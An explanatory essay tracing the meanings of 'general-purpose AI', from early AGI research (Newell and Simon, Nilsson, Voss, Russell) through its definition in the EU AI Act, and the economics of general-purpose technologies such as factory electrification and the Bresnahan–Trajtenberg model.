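# Earlier meanings of "general-purpose AI": a name for artificial general intelligence, and the economics of general-purpose technologies

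## What "general-purpose" can mean

What a writer means by "general-purpose AI" depends a good deal on the writer's field and on the date. Researchers in artificial intelligence, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, long used it loosely for machine intelligence as broad as a person's. Most people now call that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do, or learn to do, roughly the full range of intellectual tasks that humans can. Its opposite is narrow AI, which developers build for one task or a small set of tasks. Economists have a separate idea with a similar name, the general-purpose technology. Electricity is the standard example. Industries of every kind use it, it keeps improving, and it makes its users more productive inventors. Since late 2021, "general-purpose AI" has also been a category in European Union law-making, for AI that can serve many different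 purposes, whether or not its range comes near a human's.

The abbreviation GPT adds to the confusion because it has two unrelated meanings. In the names of OpenAI's models, it stands for "generative pre-trained transformer". A generative model produces new text, code or images, whereas other models only sort or score their input. "Pre-trained" refers to a long first stage of training on broad data, before developers refine the model for particular uses. A transformer is a kind of neural network with an "attention" mechanism, which helps the model focus on the most relevant parts of its input, such as the words that matter most to the meaning of a sentence (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report 2026*). Economists have used GPT as short for "general-purpose technology" since the 1990s. The title of the 2023 paper "GPTs are GPTs" plays on both meanings to express the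 hypothesis that large language models (neural networks trained on large amounts of text that can produce and process language and code) are general-purpose technologies in the economists' sense.

For the legal history, the important word in the first expansion is "pre-trained".

### Why 2021 is the dividing line

The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act on 21 April 2021. The draft sorted AI systems into risk groups based heavily on their "intended purpose", meaning the use the provider specified in the instructions, sales material and technical documentation. A program sold to rank job applicants and one sold to recommend films could therefore face very different rules even if they shared most of their code.

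That works as long as the maker knows what the product is for, but the maker of a pre-trained model often doesn't. *A Proposal for a Definition of General Purpose Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Gutierrez, Aguirre and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes fixed-purpose from general-purpose systems by when developers choose the tasks, which is before training for a fixed-purpose system and after it for a general-purpose one. OpenAI trained GPT-3, its 2020 language model, to predict the next word in a text, and developers later adapted it to translation and coding. Knowing that a model predicts words gives its maker little idea whether a customer will use it to screen tenants or write poems.

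The member states' governments took up the draft in the Council of the EU, where Slovenia held the rotating presidency in the second half of 2021. On 22 November, in the Council's *Progress report* (2021), the presidency announced a new title for AI systems with many possible purposes. One practical reason it gave was that such a system may end up in someone else's product, where its original provider has little or no influence over compliance with the law.

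A week later, the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text* (2021) defined general-purpose AI systems as those "able to perform generally applicable functions", such as recognising images or speech, generating audio or video, detecting patterns, answering questions and translating. Legally, such systems would have no intended purpose, so selling or using one, whether open-source or proprietary, would not by itself trigger any of the Act's requirements. The duties would fall on whoever gave the system a purpose. For example, a firm that built a general speech recogniser into a tool for scoring job interviews would legally become the provider of that tool.

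So the phrase entered EU law-making as the name of an exemption. Gutierrez and colleagues found few earlier uses of the term for AI systems, and these ranged from human-level machines to a medical simulation. After November 2021 the term had legal consequences, and companies and campaigners had reasons to fight over it. Four of the Gutierrez paper's five authors then worked for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that was proposing amendments to the Act. The older senses stayed in use, so 2021 doesn't divide the term's history cleanly.

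The exemption did not last. In May 2022, under the next presidency, the *French compromise proposal* (2022) proposed that general-purpose systems "should be subject to proportionate and tailored requirements" before reaching the market. By the time the final Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 (Smuha, *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council*), lawmakers had moved the core definition from systems to models. *General-purpose AI models*, a page by the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, quotes the Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", is "capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks" and can be integrated into a variety of downstream systems. The definition excludes models still in research or prototyping that have not reached the market. The Act's text, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu,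 defines a general-purpose AI *system* as one based on such a model.

The definition leaves open how much generality is "significant". The European Commission said that its AI Office intended to clarify which models count, with help from the Commission's research centre. DLA Piper's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a law firm's briefing, dates the Commission's guidelines on the scope of the obligations to 18 July 2025 and the start of the obligations to 2 August. Less than four years earlier, the label had relieved providers of duties rather than imposing them.

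The *International AI Safety Report*, a scientific assessment by Bengio and colleagues that grew out of the 2023 summit of governments at Bletchley Park, uses a looser definition than the legal one. It defines general-purpose AI as models and systems that can perform a variety of tasks and are not specialised for one function or domain. The report includes AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of biological molecules, because researchers can adapt models of this type to predict how proteins interact, find where small molecules bind, or design a class of small proteins known as cyclic peptides. A chemist might well consider these a variety of tasks, but someone who needed help with work outside biology would consider AlphaFold highly specialised.

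### Four things one might count

People disagree about AlphaFold because they count different things. Gutierrez and colleagues distinguish four dimensions of generality. Their test cases include an image classifier, which assigns pictures to categories, and AlphaGo, a DeepMind program that plays only the board game Go and has beaten the world's best players. The table below gives their verdicts on the classifier. They call AlphaGo narrow without assessing it on each dimension, so the last column shows what that judgment seems to involve.

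| Dimension | What one counts | Image classifier used in many industries | AlphaGo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | Broad kinds of action, such as language, vision or search | Narrow | Narrow |
| Domain | Sectors of the economy served, such as healthcare or education | General | Narrow |
| Task | Specific, well-defined problems, such as summarising a text | Narrow | Narrow |
| Output | Different results produced | Probably narrow | Depends on how one counts |

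Abilities and tasks are easy to confuse. Processing text is an ability that is too vague to be a task. Summarising a report, labelling data and answering a class of questions are tasks that draw on it. Conversely, driving a car is arguably one task, but it requires many abilities at once.

Output is the hardest of the four to define. If each new game counts as a new output, AlphaGo produces an enormous variety of outputs, even though it only plays Go. This may be part of why Gutierrez and colleagues base their definition on tasks, which they think an evaluator can use to compare systems however unusual their outputs are. They define a general-purpose system as one that can do a number of different tasks, either as it is or after some adaptation, including at least a few that nobody deliberately trained it to do. The classifier doesn't meet this definition, no matter how many industries buy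 it. Neither does a voice assistant assembled from several narrow models, if each model does only what its developers trained it to do.

Under the Slovenian wording, the image classifier counts as general-purpose, since image recognition is the presidency's first example. Critics thought this absurd. Triguero, Molina and colleagues (2023), in *General Purpose Artificial Intelligence Systems (GPAIS)*, report the same objection to the Council's version of December 2022, under which a simple image or speech recogniser would still have qualified. The objection is good if the aim is to single out systems that can do things their makers never trained them for. But the presidency was addressing a different problem, which can arise when a system is usable in many domains, even if it performs only one task. The maker of an image classifier may not know whether a customer will use it to sort fruit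 or to identify faces in a crowd, and this matters a great deal under a law organised by intended purpose.

None of the four dimensions measures how good a system is. Gutierrez and colleagues treat that separately as capability, meaning competence, accuracy or effectiveness. Generality is how broadly and evenly that capability is spread. AlphaGo is extremely capable but very narrow, and a system could also do a thousand things badly. The final Act's definition requires some generality and some capability, since a model must "competently" perform a wide range of tasks.

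The evenness of a system's capabilities usually gets too little attention. Bengio and colleagues describe the capabilities of leading systems as "jagged". As of February 2026, these systems could answer expert-level science questions but could still struggle to count the objects in an image. A long list of things a system can do may overstate its generality if the list omits the easy things it gets wrong.

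Confusing capability with generality also produces definitions that become outdated. Triguero and colleagues complained that other authors treated general-purpose systems and AGI as interchangeable. To separate the two, they listed complex reasoning among the marks of AGI, alongside initiative and consciousness. Two years later, as Bengio and colleagues recount, systems from Google and OpenAI solved International Mathematical Olympiad problems at gold-medal level. This is complex reasoning by any ordinary standard, but Bengio and colleagues describe the systems as specialised for mathematics, so their skill at a hard task was poor evidence of breadth.

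People who agree on every fact about a chatbot can also disagree about how general it is, because some may be judging the model and others the whole product. Few people now use a model on its own. *Artificial general-purpose intelligence*, a newsletter essay of July 2026, describes how the software around a chatbot's model passes arithmetic to a calculator and questions about current events to a search engine, which makes the whole product more general than the model. The final Act starts from the model, while Bengio and colleagues count both models and systems.

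### Breadth of ability and breadth of use

Two of the four dimensions, ability and domain, relate to the older meanings of "general". Whether a machine matches the human range is mainly a question about ability. Economists' meaning is closer to domain, though they require more of a general-purpose technology than use in many sectors. The newsletter essay illustrates the contrast with electricity, which people judged by what it could power rather than by its intelligence.

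Neither of these two kinds of generality guarantees the other. The electric motor is a standard example of a general-purpose technology, even though it has only one function, turning current into rotation, and so ranks very low on a scale of ability. That rotation drives lathes, lifts, refrigerators and trains, and manufacturers in each of those industries have designed new products around the motor.

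Suppose a laboratory builds an AI with the full intellectual range of a human being, never releases it, and eventually switches it off. The AI was general enough in ability to count as AGI, but it was not a general-purpose technology, because no industry ever used it and it made no user's research more productive.

The example still works if the potential to spread counts, as long as an hour of the machine's work always costs far more than an hour of a human expert's. The machine is then just as able as before but has no realistic prospect of wide use. Or perhaps the laboratory keeps the machine but publishes a drug that it designed. The drug has then spread, but the machine is in the position of a gifted chemist, whom no economist would classify as a general-purpose technology.

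Independence in this sense is a fairly weak claim. The two may still often go together, and a human-level AI that was cheap and on sale would very probably spread through the economy. But neither can be inferred from the other without further evidence about price, access and what buyers do with the AI.

The final Act's legal category matches neither earlier meaning. Its definition depends mainly on how many distinct tasks a model can perform, so a new model with no customers could satisfy it. The electric motor, by contrast, is considered a general-purpose technology because of a century of use. The newsletter essay equates the Act's definition with the economists' one, which is based on breadth of application and doesn't refer to human-like cognition. This is partly right, since lawmakers avoided any comparison with humans and the clause about downstream systems loosely resembles the economic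 idea.

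## General-purpose AI as a name for human-level machine intelligence

Before 2021, an AI researcher who called a system "general-purpose" could mean any of three things. The strongest claim was that the system could match people at any intellectual work they do. A weaker claim was that it could learn tasks its designers had not foreseen, at whatever level of skill. A dog can similarly learn new tasks, such as fetching a newspaper, without coming near the human range. The weakest claim was that the system had more than one application, which is true even of a spreadsheet program, which has thousands of applications but doesn't learn.

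The stronger claims more or less imply the weaker ones, but not vice versa. People learn jobs that did not exist when they were born, so a machine that matched them at everything would have to do the same, and a machine that can learn unforeseen tasks will have more than one use. Only the strongest claim amounts to AGI as most people now define it, so whether "general-purpose AI" was once a synonym for AGI depends on which claim its users were making.

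### From the General Problem Solver to "AGI"

The ambition to build machines with human-level intelligence is older than the terms "general-purpose AI" and "artificial general intelligence". In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) quotes a 1957 prediction by the AI pioneers Herbert Simon and Allen Newell that the range of problems machines could handle would become "coextensive with the range to which the human mind has been applied".

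The General Problem Solver, which Newell and Simon wrote with Cliff Shaw, was much more modest. Stanford's archive dates its copy of Newell and Simon's *Report on a General Problem-Solving Program* to 30 December 1958, and the published version followed in 1959. The program took a goal from a user, broke it into subgoals and tried to resolve each one. According to Middlesex University's *The General Problem Solver*, a set of teaching notes, it solved quite a few logic problems. "General" described the method, which did not depend on the subject matter. But a person still had to spell out the objects and permitted moves for each new kind of problem, so although the program had several applications, it could not learn new ones by itself.

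The term "AGI" has two separate origins. The earlier is *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a 1997 conference paper on military technology by Gubrud, a Maryland researcher. Gubrud feared that a country whose AI had fully automated its arms production could rearm so fast that its rivals would feel pressure to move first. He also expected wage labour to disappear, which suggests he had in mind machines with roughly the human range of abilities.

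Few people noticed, and the term spread from a different source, which Goertzel describes in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*. Around 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad abilities at the human level and beyond, and he thought their working title, *Real AI*, was too controversial. He emailed friends for suggestions, and Shane Legg, a researcher who had once worked for him, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". The editors disliked the existing term, "strong AI", partly because it implied that all other AI was weak, which seemed an unfair description of Deep Blue, the IBM program that had beaten the world chess champion in 1997. "Strong AI" also had a separate meaning in philosophy, where it concerned whether a machine that behaves as if it has a mind really has one. Goertzel had doubts about "general" too, since no real system will be good at everything.

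Voss (2002) used the two expressions together in one of the book's chapters, *Essentials of general intelligence*, where he wrote that AGI requires a "highly adaptive, general-purpose system" that can acquire a very wide range of knowledge and skills on its own. Yet his project aimed at roughly animal-level ability and left language, abstract thought and formal logic for later. He placed generality on a continuum from hard-wired responses, through a dog's learning, to human learning. He cared whether a system could acquire new skills, even if it had few so far. He also thought that this flexibility made a system less effective at any single task, and argued that Deep Blue would not have become chess champion if its designers had also wanted it to learn language, direct air traffic and diagnose diseases.

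Voss's claim was therefore about learning. Even in the book that gave AGI its name, he used the term for machines that might be far less capable than a person.

### Nilsson's employment test

In a 2005 article, Nils Nilsson, one of the early leaders of AI research, proposed an "employment test" for human-level AI. It would replace the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation. To pass Nilsson's test, AI programs must be able to do the jobs that people ordinarily do. Progress would be measured by the fraction of those jobs that machines can do acceptably. A long extract in the Foresight Institute's *robo habilis* includes his sample of job titles, among them roofer's helper, paralegal, dishwasher, geographer, and marriage and family counsellor. Nilsson expected colleagues to object that the test was far too difficult. He asked what they thought human-level AI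 meant, given that humans do all of those jobs.

MIRI's *What is AGI?* (2013) explains that Nilsson relaxed one condition of his test, requiring only that machines be able to automate the jobs, whether or not anyone actually uses them to do so. Part of his reason was that many jobs would disappear anyway, as the manufacture of buggy whips had.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) adopted the test as a working definition of AGI. It suggested drawing up a standard list of economically important jobs and setting machines a vocational exam for each. MIRI itself raised the obvious objection that probably no single human could pass all those exams, so a machine would have to do more than any person can. It answered that many unusually skilled people could pass nearly all of them if they had a lifetime to train for each, and that an AGI could train much faster. That seems reasonable,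 but it makes the test depend less on what a system can already do and more on what it can learn.

Nilsson's own use of "general-purpose" also concerned learning. He contrasted automating paid work with special-purpose systems and the approach he favoured, which was to build "general-purpose, educable systems" that could learn, or be taught, any of the thousands of jobs people do. In principle, ten thousand separate programs, one for each job, could together pass the employment test, though none would be general-purpose.

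Adams, Arel and colleagues (2012), in *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence*, took Nilsson's statement as the practical goal of AGI research. They gave Watson, the IBM system that beat two champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, as an example of a system that falls short of this goal. Engineers would have had to reprogram much of Watson to move it into insurance or call-centre work, which Adams and colleagues compared to performing brain surgery on a person before each new sort of task. Nilsson's phrase is thus very close to AGI in today's sense, a single system that can handle the range of human tasks because it can learn.

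### Tests for unforeseen tasks

A workshop called Evaluating General-Purpose AI met in August 2016 alongside a European AI conference, and again in Melbourne a year later. As background, Hernández-Orallo, Baroni and colleagues (2017) explain in *A New AI Evaluation Cosmos* that laboratories had begun to release large collections of games and puzzles for training and testing AI, but it wasn't clear what a good score on them proved. One popular platform used so few Atari video games that systems could specialize in the test.

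Bieger, Thórisson and colleagues proposed measuring learning in *Evaluation of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence*, a paper for the 2016 workshop. In their account, general-purpose AI must handle a wide range of tasks, "including those not foreseen by the system's designers". Designers can't build in skills for tasks they haven't foreseen, so the system has to adapt. But most existing tests measured either whether a machine had reached a fixed level, such as human level, or what skills it had at a single moment.

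One of their alternatives measures how far learning carries over from one task to another. An evaluator trains a system on task X, then on task Y, and compares its performance on Y with what it achieves after training on Y alone. The difference is positive if, for example, practice with one kind of vehicle makes it easier to learn to drive another, and negative if the old habits interfere. The calculation doesn't include human performance, so a system with the abilities of a clever animal could score well.

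Bieger and colleagues used "general-purpose AI" and "AGI" interchangeably, and took neither term to imply human-level skill. The call for papers for the second workshop, EGPAI (2017), similarly emphasizes systems flexible enough to handle a range of tasks, including some that may become known only after deployment. It also calls these systems "general AI".

This leaves open what a "wide range" of tasks is. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues point out that doing well across all possible tasks has no meaning until someone decides how much each task counts. Legg and Marcus Hutter had proposed giving more weight to tasks with short descriptions. Hernández-Orallo preferred to weight tasks by difficulty, which he measured by the complexity of the simplest solution. Evaluators could also use the tasks that humans and other animals face every day. The choice affects how much the claim about learning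 differs from the claim about matching people. If evaluators draw their tasks mostly from human life, the systems that look most general will tend to be those most like humans.

### Russell's definition and his economic argument

Stuart Russell's definition of general-purpose AI was even more demanding than Nilsson's test. *If We Succeed* defines the term as systems that can quickly learn to do, at a high level, every kind of task that people do well, whether alone or in groups. Including groups makes the standard very high, because groups can do things that no individual can, such as designing and building an airliner. A machine could therefore equal any single person at everything and still not be general-purpose AI in Russell's sense.

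He didn't think "human-level" described such a machine well either. A search engine remembers very well but cannot plan, and the reverse is true of a chess program. AI therefore won't progress along a single scale or overtake people at one identifiable moment. By the time a system is competent in every area, its speed and memory will almost certainly have put it far ahead of people in many of them.

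Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible* is about how people could keep control of machines like this. In a 2020 McKinsey interview, *Why we need to rethink the purpose of AI*, he called AGI "a little bit of a marketing term" that came from academia. In his view, it set apart researchers who thought everyone else had lost sight of the long-term goal and was working on narrow applications. He disagreed with them, citing a group at AT&T that worked in the 1990s on reading handwritten digits for banks and the US Postal Service. The problem was very narrow, yet the work led to convolutional neural networks, which can now help diagnose diseases from scans. Russell concluded that there isn't much evidence that narrow AI exists. The example doesn't fully support that conclusion, because the technique proved to have many uses but the system AT&T built with it could only read digits.

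Russell's economic argument depends on the breadth of the system itself. For everyone on Earth to have the living standard of a person at the 88th percentile in the United States, a benchmark he admits is somewhat arbitrary, world output would have to rise almost tenfold, from $76 trillion to $750 trillion a year. At a discount rate of 5 per cent, an extra $674 trillion a year is worth about $13.5 quadrillion today (674 trillion divided by 0.05). If the gain phases in over twenty years, he puts the figure at $6.8 quadrillion.

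The last tenfold rise in output per person took from 1820 to 2010 and required railways, electricity and computers, among other things. Russell thought that general-purpose AI could produce another tenfold rise without further revolutionary inventions, by using existing technology more effectively and on a larger scale. For example, people already know how to build bridges, but building one takes many specialists, organised into layers of contractors and subcontractors. Machines with all the relevant skills could replace the entire arrangement. Russell told CNN in 2023 that things cost money largely because producing them takes other people's time. Narrow systems would presumably leave some steps to humans, and those steps would still limit output.

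The calculation estimates the monetary value of a goal and is not a forecast. Russell warned that companies or countries might hoard the technology, and that land, human attention and perhaps raw materials would become relatively more expensive.

He also did not believe, in 2022, that such systems were close. He thought it overly optimistic to expect more data and computing power to be enough, and he described the language understanding of existing systems as brittle and often parrot-like. He expected progress to require conceptual breakthroughs, for example in making decisions over long periods. He endorsed the AI pioneer John McCarthy's 1977 guess that it would take between five and 500 years. A year later he sounded less settled, telling CNN that he had been mostly sceptical of language models as a route to real intelligence, but that it was "a pretty shocking development" for well-regarded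 researchers to report "sparks" of AGI in GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model.

### How far the phrase was a synonym

Nobody seems to have counted how often researchers used "general-purpose AI", in any sense, before 2021. The closest thing to a count is a literature review by Gutierrez and colleagues, which gives no totals for the few uses it found. Their examples include software that plays several games and a text-processing tool that helps patent examiners. The least ambitious is probably Casey Bennett and Kris Hauser's 2013 simulation of clinical decisions, which predicts the consequences of different treatments or policies. It was general in that it could deal with more than one disease, a sense unrelated to AGI.

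At the other extreme, Gutierrez and colleagues placed systems with abilities comparable to or greater than a human's, citing both Nilsson and Bieger and colleagues. Nilsson belongs in that group, but Bieger and colleagues' definition sets no human standard. Treating "general-purpose AI" as an old synonym for AGI is therefore right for Nilsson and roughly right for Russell, whose definition is stricter. It is misleading for Voss and the workshops, who used the two terms together but meant a versatile learner that might be much less able than a person. The surviving examples probably also exaggerate the overlap, since people tend to find them while researching the history of AGI.

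The human-level sense remained in use after the EU adopted the phrase. In its 2023 interview with Russell, CNN explained general purpose AI as "AI that is as capable as humans", leaving out the learning in his definition. Russell said that ChatGPT was not general purpose AI, though it gave people a taste of it. European lawmakers were then negotiating rules for general-purpose AI that would cover models like the one behind ChatGPT. Russell and the lawmakers meant different things by the phrase, so they could use it differently and still agree on what ChatGPT was able to do.

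Allan Dafoe, a director at Google DeepMind, called Gemini and its competitors "general-purpose large models" on the 80,000 Hours podcast, which is closer to the lawmakers' usage. Some years earlier, while at Oxford, he had used "general purpose" in the economists' sense.

### Dafoe's three perspectives

In a 2019 slide presentation, *AI Strategy, Policy, and Governance*, Dafoe described AI as a general-purpose technology, the kind that fundamentally transforms economic, social and military processes. His *AI Governance* (2020) presented this idea alongside two other perspectives on advanced AI. In what he called the superintelligence perspective, the main challenge is an AI agent with cognitive abilities vastly superior to those of humans. He listed *Human Compatible* among the books that develop this view. The AI ecology perspective replaces the single dominant agent with a great variety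 of systems, some of them more like services or companies than agents. Together, these systems might outdo people at important tasks. In the general-purpose-technology perspective, AI resembles steam power or electricity, and even quite mundane AI can change the economy or the military balance.

The choice of perspective affects where people look for danger. Someone who expects a superintelligent agent to emerge suddenly has good reason to concentrate on the few groups most likely to build it. Dafoe illustrated the other perspective with the combustion engine, which contributed to urban sprawl, blitzkrieg and climate change. It is hard to name anyone who could have prevented these by being more careful, and he called such dangers structural risks. Even AI without general abilities might make nuclear war more likely if better analysis of satellite images and data from undersea sensors left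 one country's nuclear forces more vulnerable to a first strike.

Dafoe thought that people mainly worried about superintelligence should also study AI as a general-purpose technology, because its more ordinary effects would shape the politics and economy of the world in which a superintelligence appeared.

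## General-purpose technologies in economics

Dafoe borrowed the term "general-purpose technology" from economists who wanted to explain why growth over whole eras seems to depend on a few inventions. David's 1989 paper *Computer and Dynamo* compared two "general purpose engines", and a year later he cited an early draft by Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg. Their 1992 working paper, *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"*, which a journal published in 1995, gave the definition that most economists still start from.

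On this definition, a general-purpose technology is pervasive, meaning that many sectors use it as an input, and it has the potential to keep improving. It also has innovational complementarity, meaning that its improvements make its users' own research and development more productive. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) contrasts such technologies with the light bulb. An invention like that raises productivity growth while it spreads, but the effect fades once everybody has one.

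Bresnahan and Trajtenberg call an industry an application sector if it buys or could buy the general-purpose technology, can profit from its own research, and earns more as the technology improves. Application sectors may have nothing else in common. Transistors, for example, went into hearing aids first, then radios, and later television sets and computers.

### How factories electrified

In a steam-powered factory, one engine usually turned metal shafts that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Belts connected the machines to the shafts, so the machines had to stand in rows, and the whole network turned all day even if only a few machines were in use. Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, traces how American manufacturers abandoned this system. At first they mostly replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and kept everything else the same. In the 1890s some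 began to give each group of machines its own motor and a short shaft. Giving every machine its own motor, an arrangement called unit drive, became usual only after the First World War.

Electric motors made up less than 5 per cent of the capacity for driving machinery in US manufacturing in 1899, 25 per cent in 1909, 53 per cent in 1919 and about 78 per cent in 1929.

Cheaper power explains little of this. Driving machines in groups typically saved 20 to 25 per cent of a factory's coal, but fuel for power was only about 0.5 to 3 per cent of the cost of making a product, so the saving came to less than 1 per cent of total cost. Manufacturers gained far more from removing the shafts, which let them arrange machines in the order of the work and run cranes overhead. The US Government Printing Office added forty presses without enlarging its building. In 1901 a professor of engineering summarised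 reports that output often rose by 20 to 30 per cent with the same floor space, machinery and workers. A superintendent at the Baldwin Locomotive Works said he would have installed electric drive even if it had used several times as much power.

Many of Devine's sources were enthusiasts, and some sold motors, so they may have overstated the gains. The factories that electrified may also have been better run to begin with, which would bias comparisons with other factories. *Gains from factory electrification* (2025), a study of individual North Carolina factories between 1905 and 1926, deals with this bias partly by following the same textile mills over time. It still describes the gains as large.

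Toolmakers redesigned lathes to carry their own electric motors, and changes in the factories in turn benefited motor makers. Motors that ran on alternating current were cheaper and simpler than the older kind, but operators couldn't easily vary their speed. This limitation mattered less as factories bought more specialised machines, which ran within a narrow range of speeds. Devine could not tell whether the new motors caused the specialisation or resulted from it, as one would expect if each encouraged the other.

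### The supplier and its users

Bresnahan and Trajtenberg turned this mutual encouragement into a model. One supplier chooses the quality z of the general-purpose technology. Each application sector a then chooses its own level of technology, T_a, to maximise

π_a(w, z, T_a) − C_a(T_a)

where w is the price of the general-purpose technology, π_a is what the sector gains before paying for research, and C_a is the cost of the research needed to reach T_a. For a maker of personal computers, z would include the speed of the microprocessor, and T_a the performance of the computer built around it.

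Innovational complementarity means that the cross-derivative ∂²π_a/∂z∂T_a is positive, so a computer maker gains more from improving its computers when the chips are better. Better chips therefore lead computer makers to do more research. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg assume that this research increases the demand for chips, which gives the chipmaker a reason to improve them again.

The supplier of a general-purpose technology and its users each bear the full cost of their own research but receive only part of the benefit. This problem is called the vertical externality when it arises between the supplier and any one user. The supplier must charge more than its production cost to recover what it spends on research, but this higher price reduces what users earn from their own research. A price equal to production cost would give users the right incentive but leave the supplier with none. If the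 supplier could instead charge every user the full value of the technology, it would have the right incentive, but users would earn nothing from their inventions. No single price gives both sides the right incentive, so breaking up a monopoly supplier would not be enough.

The horizontal externality is between users. When one industry does more research and buys more chips, the chipmaker has more reason to improve them, and every other industry that uses chips benefits. No industry takes the others' benefit into account. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg thought this might explain the influence of the US Defense Department on electronics in the 1950s and 1960s. The department would pay a great deal for components that no one could yet make, and it took on some of the risk. But they did not think the buyer had to be a government, since the Bell System and IBM contributed in a similar way.

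### A worked example

In a simplified example with invented numbers, a supplier serves two sectors. The technology creates value of (1+z)(1+T) in each sector, and the supplier and user split that value equally. Research costs the supplier 2z² and each user T².

A user keeps ½(1+z)(1+T) − T², which is largest when T = (1+z)/4. The supplier collects half the value from each of the two sectors, so it keeps (1+z)(1+T) − 2z², which is largest when z = (1+T)/4. Both conditions hold only at z = T = 1/3. If the supplier and both users maximised their combined payoff, 2(1+z)(1+T) − 2z² − 2T², they would choose z = T = 1.

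| Arrangement | z | T | Total net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate decisions, value split equally | 1/3 | 1/3 | 28/9 (about 3.11) |
| Separate decisions, users keep all the value | 0 | 1/2 | 2.5 |
| Separate decisions, supplier keeps all the value | 1/2 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Joint decision | 1 | 1 | 4 |

Changing how the gains are split doesn't help, because each side would make the best choice (T for users, z for the supplier) only if it kept all the gains, and they can't both do that.

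The parties would also move away from the joint optimum if they started there and then decided separately under the equal split. With z at 1, each user would cut T to 1/2. The supplier would respond by cutting z to 3/8, the users would cut T again to about 0.34, and both values would keep falling toward 1/3.

If a third, identical sector joins, the supplier can sell the same improvement to all three, so it raises z to 15/29, or about 0.52. The payoff of each existing sector rises from about 0.78 to 0.90, although neither did anything to attract the third.

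Contracts help, but they have the same problem. Suppose the supplier and one of the two original users sign a binding agreement to maximise their joint payoff. Then z rises to 17/27, and the other user's payoff rises from 0.78 to 0.98. If the two parties to the contract split their gain equally, each gains less than the user outside it, so each user would prefer that someone else negotiate the contract.

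Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's Proposition 1 generalizes the result: separate decisions produce lower quality, less advanced users and no more application sectors than would be best for everyone. It assumes that the supplier's extra profit from a small improvement in z does not exceed the extra value of that improvement to all users combined. The example satisfies this because the supplier's share stays at half. A supplier whose share grew with quality might have a much stronger reason to improve it. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg argue that their assumption is more plausible, and add that the result may hold without it, though they could not say in which cases.

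### Forecasting the other side's progress

In the one-round model, everyone decides at once. In a second version, the supplier and the users take turns, and each new generation of chips or computers responds to the last. The outcome depends on a discount factor, a number that normally expresses how much people care about the future. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg use it to represent how well each side can foresee the other's progress, and they acknowledge that this is a shortcut. When the factor is zero, each side acts as if the other will make no further progress, and the result is the same as in the one-round model. As the factor rises, z and T are higher at every step and settle at higher levels.

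They give the example of computer makers who expected Intel to release its next microprocessor in late 1992, with at least twice the performance of the current one. Knowing this, the makers could begin designing machines for it, although they could not finish until they had a chip to test. The more Intel told them, the less time they spent waiting. A supplier and its users can therefore speed each other up by sharing credible plans, without changing any price.

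### Why the productivity gains came late

In 1987 Robert Solow, a Nobel laureate in economics, wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." David (2000), in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*, gives the figures behind the remark: total factor productivity in the United States grew by 1.43 per cent a year between 1929 and 1966, and by 0.04 per cent a year from 1966 to 1989. Total factor productivity is output relative to the labour and capital used to produce it.

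Economists suggested that official statistics might be missing the gains, or that people might have oversold computers. David preferred a third explanation, that a general-purpose technology requires new buildings, skills, habits and forms of organisation, and that these take decades to put in place. He had been defending this view since 1989 and set it out in a well-known 1990 article on the dynamo and the computer.

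His evidence was mostly about factories. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) reports that total factor productivity in US manufacturing grew by less than 1 per cent a year for about three decades, and then by more than 5 per cent a year between 1919 and 1929. Growth sped up in thirteen of the fourteen main groups of industries, which suggests a common cause. Much of the delay was rational, because few owners wanted to scrap a working mill designed around shafts, and cheap electricity from regional utilities arrived only around the First World War. *Gains from factory electrification* also points to a lack of finance and infrastructure. The IMF (2025) explains that steam had been slow partly because the sectors that used it were at first too small a part of the economy to have much effect on the total.

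Electricity was only part of the reason for the surge in American productivity in the 1920s. War and then legislation ended mass immigration from Europe, and the hourly wage of industrial workers, relative to prices, was 50 to 70 per cent higher after 1920 than a decade earlier. David and Wright think this pushed employers to hire more carefully and keep workers longer, which suited the new factories. Britain built its national grid later and then caught up quickly, but productivity growth in its manufacturing rose only from 0.6 per cent a year before 1913 to 1.9 per cent between 1924 and 1937. David and Wright suggest that much the same technology produced a much smaller surge there partly because British schools and employers were less prepared for it.

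Jovanovic and Rousseau (2005), in *General Purpose Technologies*, looked for the same pattern in the American economy as a whole. They date the electrification era from 1894 to 1930 and the information technology era from 1971, the year of Intel's first microprocessor. In their 2003 draft, productivity growth is lower in both eras than in the decades just before. But the decline around the second era began more than a decade before 1971, so the microprocessor can't have started it. The price of computing fell at least a hundred times faster than the price of electricity had, yet computers spread more slowly. One possible reason is that buyers benefit from waiting when they expect prices to collapse.

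With so few cases, the delay is easier to explain afterwards than to predict. David and Wright warned against using the dynamo to forecast the computer's future. They concluded from history that it was too early to be disappointed, but not that a surge had to come. Without that restriction, defenders of any technology that had failed to deliver could use the argument to say it was still early.

### Is the category useful?

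The economic historian Alexander Field was unconvinced by the concept of general-purpose technologies, which he called "one of the most successful memes in economic history" in 2008 (quoted in Ding and Dafoe, *Engines of Power*, 2021). He later argued that generality and importance do not always go together. The cotton gin had a single purpose and arguably large effects on productivity, whereas the felt-tip pen has many uses and changed very little. He also doubted that steam, electricity and computers had enough in common for one theory to cover them.

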